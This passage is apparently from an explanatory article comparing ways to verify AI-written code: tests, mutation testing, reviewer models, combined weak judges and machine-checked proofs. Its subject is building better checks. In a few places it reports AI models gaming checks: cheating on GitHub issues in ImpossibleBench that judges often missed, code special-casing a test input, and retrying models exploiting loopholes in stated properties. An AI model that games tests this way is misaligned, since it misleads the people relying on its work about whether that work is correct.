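A property-based test checks a general rule by automatically generating hundreds of inputs to try to break it. For the deletion function, the rule could be that every customer not on the list is still in the table afterwards. Most generators try the empty list early, so this test would almost certainly catch the error. The test takes little compute to run, but it only checks rules that someone thought to write down, and it usually misses errors that depend on timing or on another system's state.

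Mutation testing checks the tests instead of the code. If a tool changes a "less than" to a "less than or equal" and every test still passes, the tests have a gap at that boundary. The test suite has to run once for each change, which can take hours in a large project. Like line coverage, mutation testing can't reveal a check that is missing from the code, because there is no line to change.

### Review by another model

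A reviewing model can detect problems that the tests don't expose, such as a missing condition or code that special-cases one test input. At Fable 5.2's prices, reading 50,000 tokens and writing a 2,000-token report costs $0.48, about half as much as having the model do the task.

A reviewer would have to catch 88 percent of the cheap loop's errors for the loop to deliver as few errors as one strong attempt. In *ImpossibleBench*, the judges caught at most 65 percent of cheating on GitHub issues. If the reviewer caught 65 percent of errors, the loop would still deliver errors on 3.4 percent of tasks and cost about $0.50 per task. Passing visible failures to the stronger model costs half as much and delivers fewer errors.

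Weak reviewers are cheaper but can reject too many acceptable patches. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a system that used generated tests and then an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to review patches by GPT-5.4. The system rejected 21 of 32 acceptable patches, and 19 of those rejections came from the Llama model.

A strong model can also write the tests for a cheap one. In the experiments by Tao and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol wrote tests for the Qwen model, but they closed only a fifth of the gap between the two models. When GPT-5.6-sol repaired the issues itself, it solved 81.5 percent of them without such tests and 85.7 percent with tests it had written.

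### Combining weak verifiers

Several unreliable judges can be more accurate together than any one of them. Suppose each of three judges accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. One acceptance triples the odds that an answer is right. Three acceptances multiply those odds by 27 if the judges err independently, but only by 3 if they always make the same mistakes.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, a method that gives more weight to better judges. Weaver estimates each judge's accuracy mainly from how often pairs of judges agree, so it needs only a few answers that people have marked right or wrong. When it picked among repeated answers by Llama 3.3 70B to maths and reasoning questions, average accuracy was 87.7 percent, compared with 86.7 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger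 reasoning model.

Running dozens of judges on every answer takes a lot of computing, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single model with 400 million parameters to reproduce the judges' combined score. It kept 98.7 percent of the accuracy and cut the computing needed for verification by up to 99.97 percent.

Weaver chooses the best of several answers, even if all of them are wrong, so a gate for code would also need a minimum score below which it rejects every answer. The estimates also assume that the judges' verdicts are independent given whether the answer is right, which was far from true of the judges in Iyengar's maths data.

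### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every input. A developer states a property in a formal language, a model writes a proof that the code has it, and a small trusted program checks each step. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found. Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

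When a proof checker decides what is accepted, retrying is safe for the stated property. The checker doesn't accept wrong proofs by luck, so an accepted proof is just as trustworthy after a thousand failed ones. But the proof doesn't cover anything the property leaves out. The project showed, for example, that certain programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The faulty deletion function could have that property too, since it empties the customer table without crashing. Someone still has to state that customers not on the list must stay in the table, and a model that retries can find any loophole in that statement.

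### Where the cheap loop is the better choice

If better tests cut the weaker model's chance of a false acceptance per attempt from 1 to 0.1 percent on easy tasks and from 5 to 0.5 percent on hard ones, then with up to twenty attempts it would get 92.2 percent of tasks right and deliver errors on 1.3 percent, for about 4 cents per task. The stronger model achieves almost exactly the same results with one attempt and the old tests, for $1.00 per task. Better tests would help the stronger model too, but with them the stronger model would be worth its price only if an error cost more than about $78, compared with $6 under the old tests.

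Some work comes with tests of this quality. When developers move a program to another language without changing what it does, they can use the old version to get the right output for any number of inputs. They can check a faster version of a slow function against the original in the same way. Answers to sorting, file conversion and many scheduling problems are also much easier to check than to produce.

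The case for a stronger model is weaker when errors do little harm, just as it is when the tests are good. A script that draws one chart for its author, or a prototype that will be thrown away next week, rarely justifies a dollar of extra computing per task. In other work, errors can be made easier to undo. If the deletion function only marked records as deleted and removed them a month later, the company could restore the whole table, whichever model wrote the code, but only if someone noticed the error within that month.

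When errors are serious and hard to notice, reporting failure early can be more useful than another attempt by either model. Zellinger and Liu (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, let a small model decline a question instead of passing it to a larger one, since questions that are too hard for a small model are often too hard for a large one too. Across six benchmarks, none of them about coding, this lowered costs by 13.0 percent and errors by 5.0 percent on average, and the systems declined 4.1 percent more often. A coding agent could do the same if it is allowed to stop and ask for help.
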